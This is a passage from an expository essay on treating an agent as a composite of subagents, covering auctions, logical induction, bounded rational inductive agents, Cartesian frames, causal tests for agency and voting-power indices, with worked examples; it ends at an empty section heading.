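The tired person's work subagent values working at 6, and the sleep subagent values sleeping at 5. In a first-price auction, the work subagent gains nothing by bidding 6, because it would pay exactly what winning is worth to it. Suppose it thinks the sleep subagent's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. Its best bid is then 3, which wins 60% of the time and gains 3 when it wins, for an expected gain of 1.8. A bid of 5 would be sure to win but would gain only 1. If the work subagent bids 3 and the sleep subagent bids 4, the person goes to bed, even though the work subagent valued working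 more than the sleep subagent valued sleeping.

In a first-price auction, a lower bid reduces both the price and the chance of winning, so the best bid depends on what the others bid (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, 2020). A second-price auction removes this trade-off, because the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays. If both subagents bid honestly, the work subagent wins with 6 and pays 5, the sleep subagent's bid. The sleep subagent could win by bidding 7, but it would then pay 6 for something worth 5 to it.

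Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) gives the general proof that honest bidding is best whatever the others bid. Let v be what winning is worth to a bidder, and p the highest rival bid. If v is above p, an honest bid wins and gains v − p, and no other bid can gain more. If v is below p, an honest bid loses and gains nothing, while any winning bid would lose money.

The proof assumes that bidders know what winning is worth to them and care about only one auction. A subagent with little money might bid less tonight to save for a more important decision tomorrow. It might also have to estimate the reward from its plan, and the other bids could give it reason to revise that estimate, just as an oil company bidding for a field could learn from a rival's geological survey. A subagent that bids honestly but overestimates its plans will keep winning auctions until it runs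 out of money.

### Prices as beliefs

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably think there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so she should be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a theory of belief for agents that haven't had time to work everything out.

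"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the agent considers the sentence 75% likely. Every day, a separate process adds to a list of proven sentences, the agent sets new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader is a rule for turning the history of prices into orders. It is efficient if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

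Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has at most $4.50 at risk before then. After that every share is worth $1, and by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. They calculate what the trader's holdings would be worth each day under every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

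A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. Another trader might profit just by exploiting a price difference between a sentence and its double negation, without understanding the sentence. The market can therefore combine the knowledge of many specialized traders. These traders are subagents in the sense that each has its own policy, though they would fail Ngo's test of situational awareness.

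Many reasonable habits of belief follow from the criterion, because traders could exploit an agent without them. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so each price must eventually settle. Logical inductors also learn patterns before they see the proofs. If a simple program lists theorems that take longer and longer to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof won't be found until much later. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the agent learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

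### How to build a market that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one:

1. List all the efficient traders, and let one more join the market each day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the copy has left.
3. Combine all the copies into a single firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2.
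4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm's orders can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm's total gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, so the firm can't exploit the prices. If any efficient trader could exploit them, one of its budgeted copies could too, and so could the firm, since the other copies' losses are limited. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the prices. A copy that bets badly uses up its budget and stops affecting prices, much as a poor predictor loses weight in Critch's theorem.

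The search in the last step requires that traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. At any lower price the sentence is true and worth $1, so traders want to buy it, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they want to sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders, but because they must switch gradually, there is some price at which they do neither.

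The construction is far too slow to use. No computable formula can give, for every provable sentence, a date after which its price will stay near $1, because such a formula would let us decide mechanically which sentences are provable. The agent also can't choose what to think about, so someone interested in a single conjecture can't direct the market's effort towards it.

### Whether every such reasoner contains a market

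Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market can be a logical inductor. Conversely, Wentworth, who proposed the veto committee, has proved that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market that includes every efficient trader.

Suppose all the efficient traders trade at the agent's prices with a finite total budget, and one more trader, M, always takes the other side. When the others together buy three shares of a sentence, M sells three. Total holdings are therefore zero, as in any market where every purchase is someone else's sale. M could go bankrupt only if the others' possible winnings had no limit, but then they would be exploiting the prices. No efficient trader can do that, so M can trade forever with a large enough budget.

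The theorem helps classify logical inductors, because it shows that they differ only in how the traders' budgets are set and in what M does. It gives very little information about an agent's internals. M is whatever makes the accounts balance, like the second member of a logarithmic pool when we choose the first almost at will. Because M takes the other side at every price, the market would also balance at prices other than the agent's. To make the market settle on the agent's prices, M would also have to buy whenever a price was below the agent's and sell whenever it was above it, which would require M to contain the agent's beliefs already.

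An agent that reached its probabilities without traders would have the same representation. Wentworth points out that simulating a market isn't the only way to implement a logical inductor. An investigator also couldn't establish that a person or a neural network is a logical inductor by observing its beliefs, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the agent meets the criterion.

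### Promises, payments and allowances

Beliefs alone don't determine what an agent should do. The agent could use a logical inductor's prices to calculate the expected utility of each option, but that requires sensible beliefs about what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which logical inductors don't guarantee. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by using only the rewards the agent actually receives.

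Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its subagents are programs called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses among them by auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid, and the agent takes the option it recommends. The winning bid is also the agent's own estimate of the reward.
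3. The winner receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis in play receives a small allowance.

The winner's wealth therefore changes by the allowance plus the reward minus the bid, while every other hypothesis gains only the allowance. A hypothesis that bids too high loses money each time it wins, until it can no longer afford to outbid the others.

In round n, hypothesis i could receive an allowance of 1/(n × i²). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so every hypothesis eventually receives as much money as it needs to compete again. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. Over the first million rounds, all the hypotheses together receive about 24 units.

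Oesterheld and colleagues don't define a bounded rational inductive agent by this auction. They define it by two conditions that the auction satisfies.

**No overestimation** means that the agent's estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is the estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward, then

[(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must have no positive limit as T grows. In the auction, overestimates come out of the hypotheses' wealth, so if they start with nothing, the total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. After a million rounds, that is at most 0.000024 per round.

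**Coverage** means that the agent has a good reason whenever it keeps rejecting a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more reward than the agent itself estimates. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests so far, of the reward minus the promise. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

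Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis because none can promise more. To meet both, the agent has to earn about as much as the highest rewards that hypotheses promise and reliably deliver.

### An auction worked through

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between taking the bus and walking. The bus hypothesis promises 0.9, but taking the bus yields only 0.3. The walking hypothesis promises 0.5, and walking yields 0.5. The bus hypothesis starts with 3 units of wealth and the walking hypothesis with 1. This example leaves out allowances for now.

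| Morning | Bus hypothesis's wealth | Its bid | Walking hypothesis's bid | Choice | Reward | Bus hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | bus | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | bus | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | bus | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | bus | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | bus | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | walk | 0.5 | 0.3 |

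On the fifth morning, the bus hypothesis still promises 0.9 but can afford to bid only 0.6. It wins with that bid but has only 0.3 left afterwards, so the walking hypothesis takes over. Over the five bus rides, the commuter's estimates add up to 4.2 and her rewards to 1.5. The difference of 2.7 is the amount the bus hypothesis has lost. The walking hypothesis pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back, so it can go on winning indefinitely.

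If allowances later raise the bus hypothesis's wealth from 0.3 to 0.55, it outbids the walking hypothesis and the commuter tries the bus again. If the service is as bad as before, the hypothesis pays 0.55, receives 0.3 and is back to a wealth of 0.3. Its record, which stood at −3 after five rides, falls by another 0.6. Each further test needs at least 0.2 in new allowances. With an allowance of 1/n in round n, the hypothesis saves 0.2 in the time it takes the round number to grow by about 22%, so a test around round 1,000 would be followed by others around rounds 1,220 and 1,490. The tests never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the mornings.

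Retesting matters because the bus service might improve. If the bus now delivers 0.9, the hypothesis pays 0.55 and receives 0.9. The next morning it can afford to bid the full 0.9, and the commuter goes back to taking the bus.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a simpler agent, which prefers whichever hypothesis has brought the higher average reward, can favor the worse one. Suppose the agent is offered a set of numbers each day and receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. The other recommends the smallest number above one half, or the largest if none is that high. If the agent happens to test the first when the largest number is 0.4 and the second when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the second has the higher average even though it is the worse rule. Promises correct for differences in the rewards available each day. If a hypothesis recommends the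 largest number and promises exactly that number, the agent always receives what was promised, so it can't keep rejecting that hypothesis.

The auction is first-price, which would normally lead bidders to bid less than they expect to receive. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this format for simplicity and say that a second-price auction would work too. Each of their hypotheses is a fixed program, so it doesn't bid strategically. Competition from a large enough set of hypotheses keeps estimates from being too low. If one hypothesis promises 0.4 for an option that reliably yields 0.5, another recommends the same option and promises 0.5. Ngo observes that rational subagents would never bid more than they expect to receive, but they might bid much less if there are only a few of them and the auction is first-price.

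### What the agent can count on

The first guarantee covers secure payoffs. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option in each decision that pays at least some amount, which may vary between decisions. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. To prove this, consider the hypothesis that recommends the secure option and promises the secure amount. The reward is never less than promised, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the secure amounts, and because it doesn't overestimate, its average reward is at least as high as their average. In particular, no one can keep extracting money from an agent that could safely refuse to trade.

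A similar argument covers lotteries whose average payoffs an efficient program can calculate. If a lottery pays 0.5 on average, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 will build up a positive record, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. The lottery doesn't have to be truly random. Suppose one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when that amount is above 0.5.

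These guarantees require the agent to do somewhat more computing than any of its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis again and again without ever testing it.

The third guarantee concerns two such agents that repeatedly play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can secure 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than they could secure with a fixed choice, some pair of bounded rational inductive agents comes as close to it as we like. Conversely, in any pair of these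 agents, each must get at least the amount it could secure that way in the long run.

Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, even though neither agent considers how its choice affects later rounds. In the proof, the agents might always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 90% of rounds, earning at least 0.63 on average. They test hypotheses in the remaining rounds. Whenever one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 0.5, the other plays the action that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting then gets only 0.3, so its record keeps falling and the agent may reject it.

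Cooperation in this example depends on timing the tests to coincide with the other player's punishments. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but it doesn't show that two agents running the auction would end up cooperating. It also allows many other outcomes, so it doesn't predict how a given pair will play.

### When the payoff depends on the choice

In some decisions, the value of an option depends on which option the agent chooses. Suppose one envelope always contains 0.5, and a second contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the first envelope and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which envelope it was going to choose, and therefore that the other was worth more. If it also always took the better envelope, it would choose the other one, contradicting what it knew.

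A bounded rational inductive agent has no such difficulty, and it never has to work out what the second envelope would have contained. The hypothesis that recommends the first envelope and promises 0.5 is always right, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.5. The second envelope is empty every time the agent takes it. To earn 0.5 on average, the agent has to take the first envelope in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

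Philosophers have long disagreed about how to choose when someone has predicted the choice, and the theory supports one side. In a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that is sure to take option A gets 0.75, although option B would have paid 1. An agent that is sure to take B gets 0.25, and A would have paid the same. The agent that takes A does better but always has reason for regret. Minimising regret is the goal in many theories of learning, and these would favour B because an agent that takes it has nothing to regret. Bounded rational inductive agents learn to take A. Many philosophers would reject that choice because B always pays at least as much as A once the prediction has been made.

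### Limits of the market model

The guarantees of both theories hold only in the limit. A logical inductor can have absurd beliefs for a million days, and a bounded rational inductive agent can choose badly for a million rounds, without violating any theorem. The results show that a market of subagents can eventually reason and choose well, but they don't establish how well an agent with a human lifespan or a fixed training budget would do.

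Bounded rational inductive agents are also short-sighted. If repairing a bicycle is worth 0.2 this morning and makes every later journey worth 0.9, a walk worth 0.5 still wins the auction, because the hypothesis that recommends the repair receives only this morning's reward. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction for combinations of decisions could let the agent plan across them. In an older scheme called the bucket brigade, each winner pays the previous winner, so a bidder that recommends a preparatory step can receive part of the later rewards.

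Finally, a market needs something that settles its bets. Proofs do this for logical inductors and rewards do it for bounded rational inductive agents, but nothing comparable can settle whether an agent ought to care more about work or sleep. The hypotheses in a bounded rational inductive agent compete over how to get the reward, and the competition doesn't affect what the reward measures. If the tired person's reward counts only finished pages, the auction will give control to whichever subagent produces the most pages over the evenings, and the sleep subagent will win only when rest increases that total.

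Logical inductors can price sentences that can never be proved or disproved, because traders can still profit when the prices are inconsistent. A market could similarly penalise a person whose judgments about what matters contradicted one another. But many consistent sets of values would pass this test, and the market would provide no basis for choosing between them. A subagent's wealth can therefore measure how well it predicts or performs, but not how much weight its aims deserve.

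## Defining a subagent by what it controls

The accounts so far describe a subagent by its utilities, probabilities or wealth. We can also describe a part of an agent by what it can bring about. The theory of Cartesian frames defines a subagent by how its options contribute to those of a larger agent, regardless of what either wants. Under a causal test, a part counts as an agent if changing the consequences of its actions would change how it acts.

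### Agents as tables of options

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe an agent by a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the states its environment could be in, and each cell contains the world that results. In their example, a driver chooses between two roads, and each world is a number for how much she likes the outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
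|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table lists what the driver could do, but it doesn't show what she will do, because it gives no probabilities for the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and a full treatment of utility for later work. Two rows with the same entries count as one option, since choosing between them makes no difference, and identical columns are also treated as one.

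Suppose the driver discovers a country road that she would rate 6 in any weather. To compare her new table with the old one, Garrabrant and colleagues use a morphism, which is a pair of translations. The first, g, turns each option of one agent into an option of a second agent. The other, h, works in the opposite direction and turns each state of the second agent's environment into a state of the first's. The two must always lead to the same world:

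a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

Here a is an option of the first agent, f is a state of the second agent's environment, and · and ⋆ look up a cell in the first and second tables, respectively. There is a morphism from the two-road table to the three-road table that maps each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because a driver with only two roads has no option that guarantees a 6.

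*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* interprets a morphism as an interface that lets one agent play another's game, and as a sign that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. An agent can be stronger because it has more options, like a driver with a third road to choose from, or because its environment has fewer possible states, like a driver who learns that it won't rain.

### Team members and commitments

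In this theory, a team member is a subagent of the team, and an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of the same agent before the commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that several definitions of "subagent" are equivalent, and two of these definitions show how one idea covers both cases.

The currying definition takes its name from a way of splitting a function of several inputs into steps. C is a subagent of D if we can build a connecting table whose rows are C's options and whose cells are D's options. Feeding the connecting table's results into D's table must also give C's table. For a footballer, the connecting table shows what the team does for each combination of her move and her teammates' moves. The team's table then shows what happens in the match. The footballer's environment consists of her teammates and everything the team faces.

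Under the covering definition, C is a subagent of D if every state of C's environment is the translation of some state of D's environment under some morphism from C to D. Whatever situation C is in, we can then read its options as options of D. For example, once we fix the teammates' moves, each move by the footballer completes a move by the team. The definition allows more than one morphism because different moves by her teammates give different ways to read her options as the team's.

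A driver who commits to avoiding the country road is a simpler case. Her connecting table needs only one column, because every road she still allows herself was already an option for her earlier self. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of subagent additive because adding options to its table restores the original table. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options.

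The footballer is a multiplicative subagent, because the team's options are combinations of its members' options. For a subagent to be multiplicative, every option of the larger agent must appear in the connecting table. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any subagent relationship can be split into a multiplicative step and an additive one. Suppose a group of children could play football or baseball. A child on the football team is a multiplicative subagent of that team, and the team is an additive subagent of the undecided group.

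### When the whole is a subagent of its part

Suppose Alice and Bob have to pick a dessert, and Alice is in charge. She can choose cake, choose pie or delegate the decision to Bob:

| Alice's option | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Delegate to Bob | cake | pie |

If we treat Alice and Bob as a team, Bob's choice is no longer part of the environment, and only one column remains:

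| Team's option | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cake | cake |
| Pie | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team. If she delegates, that amounts to the team choosing whichever Bob would pick, cake or pie. These two cases give one morphism for each column of her table, as the covering definition requires.

But the team is also a subagent of Alice. If she commits to never delegating, her table loses its third row. The two columns are then identical and count as one, which leaves the team's table.

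Alice and the team are subagents of each other in different senses. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team but not an additive one, because dropping some of the team's options would not make the outcome depend on Bob. The team is an additive subagent of Alice but not a multiplicative one. If we reserve "subagent" for multiplicative subagents, the whole is no longer a part of its own part in this example.

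Another oddity remains. Bob has this table:

| Bob's option | Alice chooses cake | Alice chooses pie | Alice delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick cake | cake | pie | cake |
| Pick pie | cake | pie | pie |

By the definitions, Bob is a multiplicative subagent of Alice, although he is a separate person. This is because an adviser inside Alice's head, whose recommendation she could follow or ignore, would have the same table as Bob. The theory compares what agents can bring about, regardless of where they are.

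Both results depend on describing worlds only by the dessert. If each world also records who chose the dessert, the team can guarantee "cake chosen by Bob", but Alice can't, because she doesn't control what Bob picks after she delegates. Alice is then still a subagent of the team, but neither the team nor Bob is a subagent of Alice. The mutual relationship that appears when only the dessert is recorded isn't a mistake in the theory, because the team has no control over the dessert that Alice doesn't have alone. It does mean that being a subagent in this sense isn't the same as being a component.

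### Many ways to divide the same options

The theory also applies to a single person. Suppose someone can make soup, make curry, go to a pizzeria or go to a sushi bar. We can divide her into a planner, which decides whether to cook or eat out, and a selector, which decides what to cook if she cooks and where to go if she eats out. The planner has two options and the selector has 2 × 2 = 4. We can also divide her additively into a cook, who chooses between the recipes, and a diner, who chooses between the restaurants. The whole person then decides which of them takes over.

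Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any way of grouping an agent's options produces a pair of multiplicative subagents like the planner and the selector. One subagent chooses a group, and the other has a rule for choosing within each group. The planner could equally decide between "soup or pizzeria" and "curry or sushi bar". Four options can be grouped in 15 ways, 13 of which leave both subagents with something to decide. As with logarithmic pools, being able to decompose an agent into these parts is no evidence that it has them.

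You also can't tell from a subagent's table how many other subagents there are. If a bell rings whenever anyone on a team presses a button, Alice's table is the same whether she has one colleague or ten, because all the columns in which a colleague presses the button are identical.

A table also doesn't show that whatever chooses the rows is an agent. If we turn the driver's table on its side, the weather chooses between rain, cloud and sun, and the driver becomes part of its environment. The mathematics works equally well, but the weather isn't an agent, because rain would keep falling on the seaside road even if drivers came to enjoy it.

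### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm probably meets this definition, because it will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow effectively, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The weather isn't an agent under this definition either.

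Kenton and colleagues wanted a more reliable way to draw causal influence diagrams. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes these as causal models in which some variables are decisions and others are utilities that the agent's policy aims at. Arrows show which variables affect which others. Researchers use the diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, but they have often assumed which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues instead use experiments to determine which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

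In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. The diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

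An experimenter then changes how these variables depend on one another, and lets the mouse learn about each change over repeated trials:

| Change | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| None | goes right |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | goes left |
| The mouse slips 75% of the time | goes left |
| Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and then the ice changes | doesn't adapt |
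| Its choice no longer affects its position, and then the cheese moves | doesn't adapt |

The second and third rows show that the mouse's policy responds to its consequences. The fourth row shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The last row shows that the mouse adapts because of what its choice can achieve, since it stops adapting once its choice achieves nothing.

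In general, a variable V is a decision and a variable W is a utility if two conditions hold. The rule behind V must respond to changes in the rule behind W, even after the experimenter removes W's effects on everything else. This response must stop when the experimenter removes V's effects. In the example, V is the mouse's choice and W is whether it gets the cheese.

A thermostat comes close to passing Minsky's test for having a goal, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy,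 because it is fixed once training ends.

This matters when searching for subagents in trained networks. A component might look goal-directed only because training would have shaped it differently in a different environment. To pass the test by itself, it would have to adapt without further training, for example by using information in its input about how the consequences had changed.

### Testing a part of a larger agent

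Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a common design for learning systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

The test identifies both parts as agents with different utilities. The critic's utility rises as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it adapts only when the critic's predictions change.

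The critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to follow its advice, but together they seek reward, which neither seeks alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that a diagram with the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's predictions contains a single agent that does have this incentive. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-agent diagram and the coarser one accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

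To test the tired worker for a work subagent in the same way, we would first need to find an internal signal that pushes her towards working. We could then change how many pages an evening's work yields, while holding fixed the rule by which the rest of her responds. If the signal becomes stronger when the work yields more pages, it may belong to a subagent that wants pages, or it may be a gauge that registers how productive the evening would be. To find out which, we would disconnect the signal from her behaviour and let whatever produces it adjust. A gauge would still track the number of pages, but a subagent that wanted only pages would no longer have a reason to respond to them.

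The procedure has trouble with two kinds of subagent. The first is one that shares its utility with another. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a robot helps a human whose preferences it must infer from the human's actions. Because both want the same outcome, the procedure wrongly treats all their decisions as those of one agent. It would also merge two parts of a person that had the same aim, even if they had different information and decided separately.

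The second is a subagent whose actions affect only other subagents' utilities. Suppose subagent A's choice affects only B's utility, and B's choice affects only A's. A could still benefit from its policy if B rewarded it for being helpful. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't use their policies to influence others in this way, and their procedure fails to identify A's choice as a decision. This is a serious limitation for modelling coalitions, because subagents that trade favours or make binding promises benefit in this way.

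### What an investigator has to supply

Before we can use a Cartesian frame, we must decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, which options the agent has, and how finely to describe the worlds. A trained network follows fixed rules, so we can't determine from its physics which of the things it doesn't do should count as options. Once we have made these decisions, we can use the theory to compare any two ways of dividing the system, but not to determine whether either matches the system's internal structure.

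The causal test can rule out a proposed subagent, but it requires more of the investigator, who must choose variables that she can measure and change, and must be able to change the rules that connect them. The result depends on which variables she chooses. The procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility if she leaves the cheese out of the diagram, and as its decision if she leaves out the mouse's choice instead. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only for agents that maximise expected utility in every situation and always break ties in the same way, so it could miss a subagent that ran on habit.

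The two theories can be used together, with frames supplying candidate subagents and the causal test checking them. Suppose all restaurants raise their prices equally and a person who used to go to the pizzeria starts making soup. If she contains a planner that decides whether to cook, its rule has changed. But if her planner decides between "soup or pizzeria" and "curry or sushi bar", it may be working as before, and the selector's rule has changed instead. Her choice of dinner doesn't show which description is right, so the investigator has to find the internal variables that carry the two decisions and see which one responds.

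Even then, the causal test would count the planner and the selector as one agent if both served her enjoyment of dinner. This suits a definition of subagents as parts with aims of their own, since dividing labour doesn't create a second aim. But neither theory measures how much influence a part has, so a part that decides every dinner and a part that decides one dinner a year could both pass the causal test.

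## Measuring how much each subagent influences a choice

A subagent's influence is how much its vote, bid, state or policy changes what the composite agent does. For example, a planner that decides what someone eats every evening has more influence on her than one that decides once a year. Each account of subagents has a different number that might measure this influence.

| Quantity | What it measures | What an investigator must know |
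|---|---|---|
| Bargaining weight | how much one unit of the subagent's utility adds to the total | every subagent's utility scale |
| Pooling weight | how closely the pooled distribution follows the subagent's | each subagent's whole distribution |
| Market wealth | the most the subagent can bid | its account, and its rule for bidding |
| Chance of being pivotal | how often changing its vote would change the result | the voting rule, and how likely each pattern of votes is |
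| Effect of an intervention | how much the outcome changes when someone removes or alters the subagent | where the subagent is, what to put in its place and which outcome matters |

### Weights and wealth

The weights in Harsanyi's sum don't indicate how much influence each subagent has until someone fixes the utility scales. Suppose a health subagent with a weight of 0.1 rates soup at 10 and pizza at 0, while a pleasure subagent with a weight of 0.9 rates pizza at 1 and soup at 0. Soup scores 1 and pizza scores 0.9, so the person eats soup, even though pleasure has nine times health's weight. If we rescale health's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and raise its weight to 1 to keep the totals the same, health has 53% of the total weight and pleasure has 47%.

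One way to fix the scales is to give each subagent's worst option a 0 and its best a 1, but the weights then depend on which options are available. Suppose the freezer also contains a tub of ice cream, which health rates at −10 and pleasure at 1. The person never chooses it, because its total is −0.1, but it doubles the range of health's ratings, so rescaling now gives health a weight of 69%.

Even on an agreed scale, a subagent's weight affects the choice only when subagents disagree. If three subagents have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and all prefer soup, removing the one with the most weight doesn't change the choice. If the weights are instead 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the first two subagents want different dinners equally strongly, the third decides between those dinners.

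Pooling weights have a similar scale problem, since a subagent with a more extreme distribution needs less weight to have the same effect. Wealth avoids this problem because every subagent in a market bids in the same currency. But wealth only limits how much a subagent can bid, so a rich subagent that doesn't care what the agent eats for dinner has no effect on that choice.

### Counting pivotal votes

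If subagents vote, we can count how often each one's vote changes the outcome. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose members have 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal, so all three are equally powerful.

A voter is pivotal if the others' votes leave the result in its hands. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, is the share of the possible combinations of the other members' votes in which this happens. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations, so

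Banzhaf index of i = (number of combinations in which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, uses a well-known example in which three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Call them A, B and C. Three coalitions can pass a proposal:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
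| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is pivotal three times, and B and C once each. For each member, the other two can vote in four ways, so the indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Analysts often divide each index by their total to get shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Napel advises care with these shares because they are no longer probabilities of being pivotal.

The Shapley–Shubik index imagines that members join in support of a proposal one at a time, and credits the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota. In the six possible orders, that member is:

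- B in the order A, B, C
- C in the order A, C, B
- A in the other four orders

The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

By either index, B with 49 votes has no more power than C with 1, because each can win only with A's help. If the quota rises to 52, A and C can no longer pass anything together. C is then never pivotal, and B becomes as powerful as A.

Votes of 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 produce the same winning coalitions as the original example. Someone who watched this committee vote could at best learn which coalitions win, and many sets of weights would fit that list. Some rules, including the US federal legislative process with its two chambers and presidential veto, cannot be represented as weighted votes. The indices still apply to these rules because calculating them requires only the list of winning coalitions.

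### How often each coalition forms

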